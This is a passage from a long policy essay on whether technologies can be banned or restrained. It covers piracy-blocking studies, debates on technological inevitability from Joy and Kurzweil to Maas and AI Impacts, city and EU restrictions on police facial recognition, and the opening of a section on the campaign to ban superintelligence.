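Each round of blocking cut visits to the blocked sites by about 80 per cent or more. In 2012 the heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to The Pirate Bay to 12, but their visits to other BitTorrent sites rose from 80 to 103. After the larger rounds, affected users increased their visits to paid streaming sites by 7 to 12 per cent. Danaher and colleagues think that users can easily replace one familiar site, but that finding and learning to use several new ones takes enough effort to make a subscription attractive.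 The 2014 results are the most reliable because they come from individual records of 24,620 people. For the earlier years the researchers had only averages for ten groups of users, and the 2013 rise in visits to paid streaming sites is less certain under a stricter statistical test. Visits to the unblocked piracy sites were also falling slightly before the 2014 order, so the block may have caused only part of their later decline.

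Later studies in other countries found similar gains. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that blocking 380 sites in India in 2019 raised visits to legal services by 8.1 per cent, and blocking a further 173 raised them by 3.1 per cent. In Brazil, blocking 174 sites in 2021 raised visits by 5.2 per cent, but some users moved to other piracy sites. Each of these studies covers only a few months. Hollywood's trade body, the Motion Picture Association, partly funds the research centre that produced the British, Indian and Brazilian studies, although the researchers say they operate independently.

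Closing a single site can also increase legal viewing. In November 2015 Brazilian police shut MegafilmesHD, a piracy site that, like kino.to, provided links. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) found that affected users then made 20 per cent more visits to similar piracy sites but also 6 per cent more to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely than others to switch to Netflix. Netflix was not available in Germany when kino.to closed, which may partly explain why the two closures had different effects, though the countries differed in many other ways.

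Punishing users could also work while they expected the punishment to continue. Danaher and colleagues cite a Swedish law that made it easier to take file sharers to court. Music sales rose by 36 per cent for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

### What legal services changed

*Elvis Is Returning to the Building* (Poort and Weda, 2015) compares Dutch surveys from 2008 and 2012. The share of the population that shared files without permission fell from 38 to 27 per cent. Music sharing dropped substantially, but sharing of films and television series almost doubled. Over those years the Dutch gained good legal music services, while legal services for films remained poor. A change in attitudes to copyright, or in the risk of getting caught, would not easily explain why music and film sharing moved in opposite directions.

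Film piracy then fell as well. A market researcher found that the share of Dutch people downloading music and films from BitTorrent sites fell from 41 per cent in November 2013, soon after Netflix arrived, to 27 per cent in January 2017 (NL Times' *Piracy in Netherlands continues to decline as legal alternatives take over* (2017)). In Norway, piracy was already declining before a new copyright law gave the authorities more power to act against websites, according to World IP Review's *Report reveals dramatic fall in online piracy in Norway*. A Norwegian lawyer attributed the decline to cheap, easy streaming services such as Spotify.

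These falls are larger than those in most of the enforcement studies, but they are weaker evidence of cause. They come mostly from surveys that relied on people admitting to piracy and were taken years apart, while many other things changed. Enforcement probably also helped the legal services, which would have found it harder to charge for music if Napster had stayed open. Still, the Dutch split between music and films is hard to explain without the legal services. Two Amsterdam researchers, João Pedro Quintais and Joost Poort, concluded that affordable legal supply reduces piracy more effectively than lawsuits or blocking, according to TorrentFreak's *Legal Options Are a Better Way to Beat Piracy Than Enforcement*.

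The owners of the music gained little from the fall in piracy. Norwegian music revenue rose by only 1.5 per cent between 2009 and 2014, before allowing for inflation, according to TorrentFreak's *Unprecedented Music Piracy Collapse Fails to Boost Revenues*. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, by Aguiar and Waldfogel, found that Spotify displaced both piracy and paid downloads, with one fewer track sold for every 137 streams, and left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. Record companies had to accept a different way of selling music, at prices people would pay even though they could copy it for free.

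### How far the comparison holds for AI

Released weights are as hard to recall as PGP or a pirated song. But the piracy studies suggest that governments could reduce casual use by acting against the websites that distribute weights and the companies that run open-weight models for customers. They would need to act against many at once, because if they blocked only one site, its users would move to another. A hosted model that is cheap and easy to use may draw even more people away from downloaded ones, much as Spotify drew people away from file sharing.

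As with Prohibition, that approach would work badly on the most determined users. People who want to watch a film are usually content with Netflix, but a hosted model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is no use to someone planning one.

The comparison with AI is weakest for new, stronger models, so the failure to contain PGP is weak evidence that governments cannot limit the training of frontier models. Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely by himself, and volunteers with ordinary computers improved it in the next version. Two programmers wrote Gnutella, and outsiders rebuilt it after AOL withdrew it. A government that stopped every software company from working on encryption or file sharing would still have had to deal with thousands of capable hobbyists. Volunteers can adapt an existing AI model in much the same way, but they cannot copy the hardware needed to train a much stronger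 one.

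## Is technology inevitable? Surveys of abandoned and delayed technologies

Many people assume that somebody will eventually build any technology that is possible and useful, whatever governments decide. If so, a ban on AI systems that do not exist yet will fail sooner or later, even though there are no copies to recall. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued about this in 2000. Since 2022, several researchers have tested the assumption by listing technologies that people delayed or abandoned.

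### Joy's call for relinquishment, and Kurzweil's reply

Joy was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms). He most feared that their products would copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one robot could become many. He also expected these technologies to need no rare materials or large factories, so a small group could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone.

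Joy rejected two other remedies. Settling space would leave most people behind. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of tiny machines to destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy thought the shield might attack living things too. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

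Joy's main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. According to Joy, the country recognised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them, so not creating them would be safer. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union secretly kept making them.

Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Companies wanted the new technologies for ordinary commercial reasons, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and firms would have to reveal trade secrets. He hoped that scientists would adopt a code of ethics and report violations. He also thought there was little time, because ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely and can't be taken back once they are out.

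Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He agreed that the dangers were real and expected that an ordinary laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought it impossible to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because many groups with different aims were all making things smaller and there was no single project to cancel. He also thought a halt would be undesirable, because it would deny treatments to people with cancer and be "economic suicide" for a country or company. It would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise to themselves.

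Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build machines that could replicate in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which replicators had to fetch their instructions from a secure central server. An operator could stop them by withholding the instructions, much as the developer of a hosted AI model can switch it off. Kurzweil said he and Joy disagreed only about how broad a relinquishment should be. The futurist Max More was less conciliatory, and in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that coercive enforcement would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

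Kurzweil's warning about underground work is convincing for anything a small team can do in a rented laboratory, but less so for training a frontier model, which is much harder to hide. He also took comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. But deaths from an epidemic cannot be undone the way an infected computer can be repaired.

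Joy's forecast about molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from atoms, shows how hard it is to learn from technologies that never appeared. He thought a breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years. Nobody has built an assembler, although no government banned them. If governments had adopted Joy's proposal in 2000, its supporters might now credit it with preventing them.

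### Maas's list of paths untaken

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argued against technological inevitability in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The essay gives a sample of the examples he had been collecting of technologies that were delayed, restrained or abandoned. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, he put the total at about 160 candidate cases.

| Result | Reason suggested | Example |
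|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, introduced to weaving in 1733 |
| Delay | Confusion about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed |
| Delay | Cultural preference | Electric cars in the early twentieth century |
| Delay | Government policy | Firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns |
| Delay | Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons |
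| Delay | Earlier investment in a rival approach | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI models |
| Abandonment | Concern about risk, and treaty commitments | Cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets |
| Abandonment | Treaties | The weather control programmes of the Vietnam War |
| Abandonment | Risk and cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Abandonment | Conflicts of interest within the state elite | French hovertrains |

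Maas also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Maas suspects that his list is too short. People are less likely to remember the weapons that countries decided against than the ones they built. They also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so overlook the decision to stop.

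He said that many cases on the list needed much more analysis, and that his ratings of how strong each act of restraint was, and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, were subjective. He found that treaties, reputation, public pressure or genuine concern about risk had made the difference in only "a few cases". He also thought AI lacked several features that had helped in the past. Developers of earlier technologies had often worked for a long time without a profitable product, whereas AI companies can sell each model as they go. A single institution had often controlled the earlier work, and the public had often disliked it.

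### Grace on economic pressure

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) for people who feared AI but dismissed any attempt to slow it. She argued that the economic forces behind AI are weaker than these readers suppose. If a machine would probably kill its makers, they have no more motive to build it than any other useless machine, unless they misjudge the danger or care more about a nearer reward. The possibility of misjudgment matters because AI companies and their critics disagree about this danger.

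Grace also listed valuable technologies that she guessed had advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. They included human cloning, nuclear energy and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She reported that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

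Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Penicillin shows that a badly needed technology can be delayed, but because it did eventually arrive, it does not show that a technology can be stopped permanently.

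Grace criticised people for treating any limited obstacle as worthless, such as by assuming that a temporary pause gains no time or that a rule with gaps achieves nothing. She said the first guess about whether slowing AI was right should be "probably", though she did not claim to know.

### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts then studied a few cases in detail through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for technologies that some actor could have expected to profit from but did not pursue because of harms to others. This excludes most inventions that simply failed in the market. By 2023 the group had investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

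Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Before 2006, a taboo kept scientific papers on the subject to one or two a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen then broke the taboo, and scientists published more than 50 in 2009. But opponents stopped both outdoor experiments that researchers attempted after 2010. Heninger thinks no country has gone ahead because governments will not spray the particles until experiments have measured the risks, and opposition prevents the experiments.

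Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, so the temptation was smaller than the trillions suggest. The restraint was also incomplete. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. A few balloons cannot cool the planet, but they show that entrepreneurs may not follow a norm held among scientists.

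Countries made different choices about nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* notes that France gets 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, while Italy has rejected them completely. Germany got 30 per cent from them in 2010 and closed its last plants in April 2023. In the United States, safety rules multiplied construction costs by ten, according to Rick Korzekwa's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts), which draws lessons from Heninger's research.

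Korzekwa noticed that limits on building reactors also slowed their improvement. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and the cost tends to follow a power law:

cost per kilowatt = starting cost × (total capacity built ÷ starting capacity)^−b

If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and high costs discouraged further building. A ban on using AI might slow its improvement in the same way, but Korzekwa was very unsure of this, because a laboratory might make dangerous progress while releasing very little.

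Nuclear power is also a case of delay, and the delay may be ending. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms, which want power for data centres, among the main backers of an American revival. Public fear may not have been the main obstacle before. In *New Nuclear Responsibility*, Pendleton, Levite and Dalton attribute the earlier disappointments to construction delays and cost overruns as well as to worries about safety and waste. Regulation caused some of those overruns, but probably not all.

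In the third case, infecting volunteers on purpose might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa points to the incentives of the ethics boards and regulators that approve medical research, who get the blame if a trial they allow goes wrong but little credit if it saves lives. Scientists still run these trials for other diseases, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* calls them standard practice for testing vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever.

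Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases was whether anyone could have captured the value. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everybody, and a drug company might have earned little extra from an earlier Covid-19 vaccine. He expected the profits from AI to be easier to capture, and cited Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as evidence that companies agreed. If he is right, AI companies have a stronger financial incentive to proceed than anyone did in his cases.

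### How far these lists can be trusted

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier work, and then chose promising examples. This method can show that people sometimes resist a valuable technology, but not how often, because nobody made a matching list of valuable technologies that people did not resist.

The causes are also disputed. Maas wrote that electric cars had once held an equal share of the American market, but declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader, Gietelink Oldenziel, found this deeply implausible. He thought electric cars probably declined because batteries could not compete with petrol engines until recently, and noted that the energy a battery can hold for its weight or size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. The two explanations overlap, since electric cars seemed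 feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need cranking by hand. Greater demand might also have funded better batteries sooner. But if weak batteries were the main reason, the electric car was a product that did not yet work well enough, and we can learn little about restraint from it.

The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, proposes a strict test for claims that an invention could have come earlier. A historian should show that every necessary part, material and manufacturing process was available at the earlier date, because even a minor detail can make a machine impractical. Few of Maas's 160 cases have been checked this way.

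For a 2026 study, the writer Brian Potter asked Claude, an AI model, when each of 166 inventions first became possible. In the results quoted by (Roughly) Daily, 107 inventions (64 per cent) appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date. When Potter instead used the date at which an invention would have become straightforward, the share rose to 90 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the example of the aeroplane, which needed a light, powerful engine. Such engines became available around 1880, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

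Potter's results support the idea that technology is inevitable, but his sample has its own bias. It includes only inventions that somebody made, so it doesn't show how many possible inventions never appeared. The dates also depend on an AI model's judgement. His study counts a gap of 50 years as short, but that would be a very long time for people hoping to make AI safe.

Many of the cases of restraint were only delays. Electric cars, for example, are back on the roads. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", but other researchers carried on and AI advanced. A long delay might still be enough for a supporter of a moratorium, though it would disappoint an abolitionist.

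### Preventing an invention and preventing its spread

In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger also argues that governments can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop others from copying something that already exists. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities that combine skilled people, capital and reliable laws. If regulation destroys such a centre, the work usually does not just move abroad. But once a technology exists, other countries can see that it works and learn from the designs and the people who made them.

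He again cites nuclear power, where American rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. He also argues that India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons roughly like those of the 1940s and 1950s but have not overtaken the superpowers. Most of the worldwide pauses he knows of have lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last for centuries.

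AI fits this pattern only in part. Its leading researchers work in both the United States and China, so regulation in one country would leave a strong research centre in the other. AI research is also easier to do remotely than most laboratory work. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Heninger also expects that if governments stopped large training runs for a long time, money and talent would leave the field and the search for more efficient methods would slow down. That would make a limit on hardware last longer.

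A reader of Heninger's essay objected that "historical analogy is blind to unprecedented change" and expected cheap AI chips and autonomous drones to make surveillance far less expensive within 10 to 20 years. Cheaper surveillance would help a government enforce a ban, but it would also bring the police state that Heninger considers unnecessary.

A ban on superintelligence looks more practical than a recall of open-weight models, because superintelligence has not yet been invented and the models have already spread. But how practical a ban would be depends largely on how much remains to be invented. If superintelligence needs only more chips and refinements to current methods, most of the necessary knowledge is already public, and a ban would have to restrict the equipment needed to apply it. If it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, limits on research could also delay it.

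In the history of language models, equipment seems to have mattered more than ideas. According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, many of the essential ideas circulated long before anyone put them into practice. In 1990, for instance, more than 30 years before ChatGPT, Jeffrey Elman proposed using neural networks to predict the next word. Maas suggests that neural networks were delayed for decades because hardware and funding favoured a rival approach. Both accounts support controlling chips more than knowledge, almost the reverse of what Joy recommended.

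### Is AI's progress already locked in?

Some recent arguments for inevitability are based on money that companies have already committed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written that some future progress is "already locked in" because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing centres. This is a reasonable forecast, since owners will want to use what they have paid for, but a government can close expensive equipment that still works, as Germany did with its nuclear reactors. The investment makes stopping more costly and gives more people a reason to oppose it. This fits the second part of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is harder to control once it is established.

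Other writers think that believing a technology is inevitable helps to bring it about. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) observes that even Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of AI, describes it as an outside force that people must adapt to, whereas most scholars of technology think that societies shape their machines. The article cites the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939, warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning led to the American bomb programme, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. The Americans could not have known that at the time, and assuming it would have been a terrible risk. They might have avoided the race only if they had been able to check what the Germans were doing.

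The journalist Karen Hao argues that calling AI inevitable is a political choice that closes off debate and protects a few companies from accountability. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* reports that her argument inspired the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, labour organising and local campaigns against the industry worldwide. The claim that AI is unstoppable could still be true even though companies benefit when people believe it. The list suggests that AI now faces some of the public dislike that Maas found missing in 2022. To judge whether resistance works, a researcher would also need to count the projects that went ahead despite it.

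## Facial recognition: banning the use of an AI technology that is everywhere

Facial recognition was already unlocking phones and sorting photos when San Francisco barred its police from using it in May 2019. The city's ordinance restricted who could use the technology. It did not try to eliminate the software, which was beyond the city's power, and companies remained free to sell and improve it. Most later American bans worked the same way, so they show how much a government can achieve without controlling copies of the software.

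Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, and two photos of the same person should give similar lists. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored list. Police usually compare an unknown face, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with millions of others, and an officer picks from the closest matches. Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes a camera and sends an alert when someone resembles a person on a watch list.

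### Why campaigners wanted a ban

Much of the early criticism was about errors. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after software wrongly matched him to blurry footage of a watch thief, and held him for 30 hours, as Prospect recounts. Errors add up quickly when cameras scan crowds:

false alerts = people scanned × false match rate

If the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000 and cameras scan 50,000 people in a day, the system wrongly flags about five of them. Even if it also correctly flags three people on the watch list, most of that day's alerts are wrong.

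Campaigners also had an objection that more accurate software would not resolve. A system that never made a mistake would let police follow everyone more reliably, including people on their way to a protest or a clinic. London police scan passers-by from parked vans, and the city said the programme had never led to a false arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, still objects that the vans treat everyone as a potential suspect.

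In 2018 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for banning facial recognition before it became entrenched. They expected any permitted use to grow, because people can't easily hide or change their faces and the cameras and photo collections already existed. A year later the researcher Luke Stark called the technology "the plutonium of AI", too dangerous for all but a few tightly controlled purposes.

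Other critics of AI defend refusal more generally. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote in 2016 about "informed refusal", the counterpart of informed consent. Chelsea Barabas, whose team at MIT turned from modelling defendants to modelling judges, writes that "refusal is a beginning that starts with an end", by which she means that people who refuse to build something should then address the injustice behind it. Prospect also quotes Sharlyn Grace, an organiser in Illinois, who says abolitionists must "shrink the system now", before they have the power to end it. A ban on police use fits that strategy, and Gorz might have called it a non-reformist reform. Some organisers want much more, and say in MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), a factsheet on New Orleans, that surveillance technologies "should be banned outright".

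### The case for warrants, tests and audits

Reformists reply that facial recognition helps solve serious crimes. After ten inmates escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025, police used it to identify one of them the same day, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Reformists would keep such uses and guard against misuse. Massachusetts, for example, passed a law in 2020 that requires police to get a court order for most searches.

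Audits and limits on arrests address what went wrong in the Williams case, where police treated a computer's suggestion almost as proof. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop arresting people on a face match alone and to audit its past cases. Accuracy tests help less, because laboratories can't reproduce every blurry image or a detective's judgement when choosing among lookalikes. Hartzog and Selinger feared that lawful use would grow, as well as mistakes, and none of these safeguards fully addresses that concern.

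### City bans and company moratoria

San Francisco was the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Many more followed after Minneapolis police murdered George Floyd in May 2020. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that, by a trade group's count, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use.

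Three large technology companies also announced limits on their facial recognition products in June 2020. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law governing it, and Congress still has not passed one.

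These were developer-focused stops, and as the argument from availability predicts, police could buy from other suppliers, and many did. IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded, because in 2023 the company signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics system that included face matching. But the companies lent support to the idea that police use needed new laws, and the city bans covered software from every supplier.

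### Searches by other agencies

Some police officers got around the bans by asking colleagues elsewhere to run searches for them. Documents that MacMillan obtained showed that Austin police had received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, a nearby suburb, since Austin's ban in 2020. They had explicitly asked for at least six of them. "That's him! Thank you very much," one officer replied. Austin's council had foreseen this and forbidden city employees to use the technology or any information obtained through it.

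San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which found a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the law, but the city imposed no penalty. In Pittsburgh, a councilman warned in 2020 that a local ban would be "window dressing" because the city's police could still benefit from the state's system.

Such evasion is hard to detect. Police often leave facial recognition out of their reports, and in most places prosecutors don't have to tell defendants that it led to their arrest. The 13 Austin searches are therefore a minimum. Even so, police in New York, which has no ban, ran far more: over 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. New York has roughly nine times Austin's population, which explains only a small part of the difference. The bans probably ended most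 routine use, though unrecorded searches can't be counted.

### How New Orleans and Virginia loosened their bans

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but its police and mayor soon asked for it back. In 2022 the city council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where two examiners had to agree on any match. The council also required quarterly reports and forbade arrests based only on a match, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*.

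Police bypassed these fairly strict reforms as well. From early 2023 they received live alerts from Project NOLA, a private charity run by a former officer, Bryan Lagarde. The charity had more than 200 face-recognition cameras, mostly on private buildings, and a database of over 30,000 people. When a camera spotted someone on the charity's watch list, officers got the person's name and location on their phones. The Washington Post found that police had reported none of these cases to the council. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, whereas the official procedure had led to one since October 2022. Investigators had a reason to avoid the lawful route, which they complained was slow.

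The city's top prosecutor, Jason Williams, saw no breach of the ordinance. He compared Lagarde's tips to those of a neighbour who looks out of her window and calls the police. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries that private surveillance lets police avoid the legal limits on their own surveillance. He called the arrangement a "shell game" in Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). His view fits the records better, because officers also made requests of their own. In one theft case, a detective supplied photos of the suspect and asked for help finding him.

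The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, about two months after reporters began requesting records. A proposal to legalise them stalled, and its sponsor withdrew it that August. But the cameras kept running, and Lagarde said he still passed matches to state and federal agencies and sent unsolicited tips to city police. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* described the network as still growing in the summer of 2026.

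Virginia replaced a ban on facial recognition with regulation. In 2021, at a time of great anger at the police, it barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature approved. A year later, as worries about crime grew, the legislature approved a list of uses. The software must identify people correctly at least 98 per cent of the time in federal tests, with little difference between demographic groups. Live tracking remains illegal.

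### The European Union's prohibitions

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, cited biometric surveillance in public spaces as something a society should be able to reject. "We don't want that kind of AI to be used, period," she said. The EU's AI Act comes closer to that than any American federal law. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited eight practices, four of which concern faces and other biometric data. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes two additions that took effect on 2 December 2026.

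| Prohibited practice | Main exceptions | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | None | February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or similar traits | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data | February 2025 |
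| Live identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims, missing people and serious suspects, and prevention of imminent threats | February 2025 |
| Generating intimate images of real people | The person's explicit consent | December 2026 |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The exceptions for police make the ban on live identification look much like a warrant system. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* allows officers to use the technology to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

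Police can also search recorded footage afterwards, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not prohibit. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2027 or 2028, depending on the system (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The distinction between live and later searches mattered in 2025, when Hungary let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. Whether that broke the Act depended partly on how soon after filming the police compared the faces.

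A company that breaks Article 5 of the AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who makes abusive images at home with an open-weight model may be committing a crime under other laws, but the Act applies mainly to whoever supplied the tool.

### Clearview AI and face-search sites

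In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company had built a face-search tool and decided not to release it. Clearview AI, a small New York firm, later built one. Its programs collect photos of faces from public websites and record where each appeared, so a police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find out who it is. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, puts the collection at 60 billion faces.

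Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of more than €95 million. That includes €5.2 million that France added in 2023 because the company had not shown that it obeyed an earlier order. Clearview has no office in the EU and kept operating. Vlačihová concludes that Europe's attempt to enforce its privacy law against the firm is going badly.

Britain's regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power to do so, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. British law applies to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview denies doing so and also argues that its work for foreign governments is exempt. The campaign group Privacy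 International replied that only governments themselves can claim that exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview told the court a deletion order could end its business. If so, Clearview is easier to stop than its survival suggests. Its database, like a hosted AI model, sits on computers the company controls. European regulators have failed so far because the company is out of their reach, which is a different problem from stopping software that thousands of people have copied.

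American courts do have power over Clearview. The company settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling access to most private businesses nationwide. In a separate case, a settlement would have given people whose photos it had collected a 23 per cent stake in the company, so their compensation would have grown with its success. A federal appeals court threw out that settlement in July 2026, calling its benefits "meager" (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

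PimEyes, another face-search site, is open to the public. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to camera glasses and other software. Within a minute or two, they could learn the names, and sometimes the addresses, of strangers they passed. They did not release their program, but they had built it largely from services anyone could use.

### Police, shops and private individuals

The bans worked best on public bodies. San Francisco's breaches became public because its police had to file a yearly report. In New Orleans, the ordinance gave Kirkpatrick a legal reason to switch off alerts from a technology she supports. Both cases also show that discovering breaches is not enough if they have no consequences.

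City and state bans in the United States also do not bind federal agencies. A July 2026 post on Techdirt's *clearview* page describes a leaked document listing facial recognition apps available to immigration officers. Two months later, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring such systems and withhold some grants from states without a similar ban (Mills, 2026, in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The ACLU had filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests that year, in Maryland and Florida.

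Governments can sometimes restrict private companies' use of facial recognition too. Portland, Oregon, has barred most businesses from using it in places open to the public since 2021. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security, after its stores wrongly accused customers of shoplifting. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms it developed from them. In New York, Madison Square Garden has used facial recognition to turn away lawyers. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has backed a city bill against its use in businesses open to the public, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P.

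A large store has cameras, employees and a reputation, so someone may notice a breach and complain. A stalker who uploads a photo to a face-search site at home leaves little for a city inspector to find. Regulators could act against the site, but only if they can reach its owners. Police surveillance, like drinking, does more harm as it becomes routine, so a ban that stops most searches still prevents much of the harm.

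## The campaign to ban superintelligence, and the laws that reformists passed

In 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to pause for six months. By September 2026 their allies in Congress were proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences for anyone who broke it. Congress has not passed a ban. Reformists have had more success, mainly in the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let companies build powerful models if they publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

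### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The signers of the March 2023 open letter wanted all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. The pause would have applied only to stronger successors, so people could have kept using GPT-4 and companies could have kept improving it.

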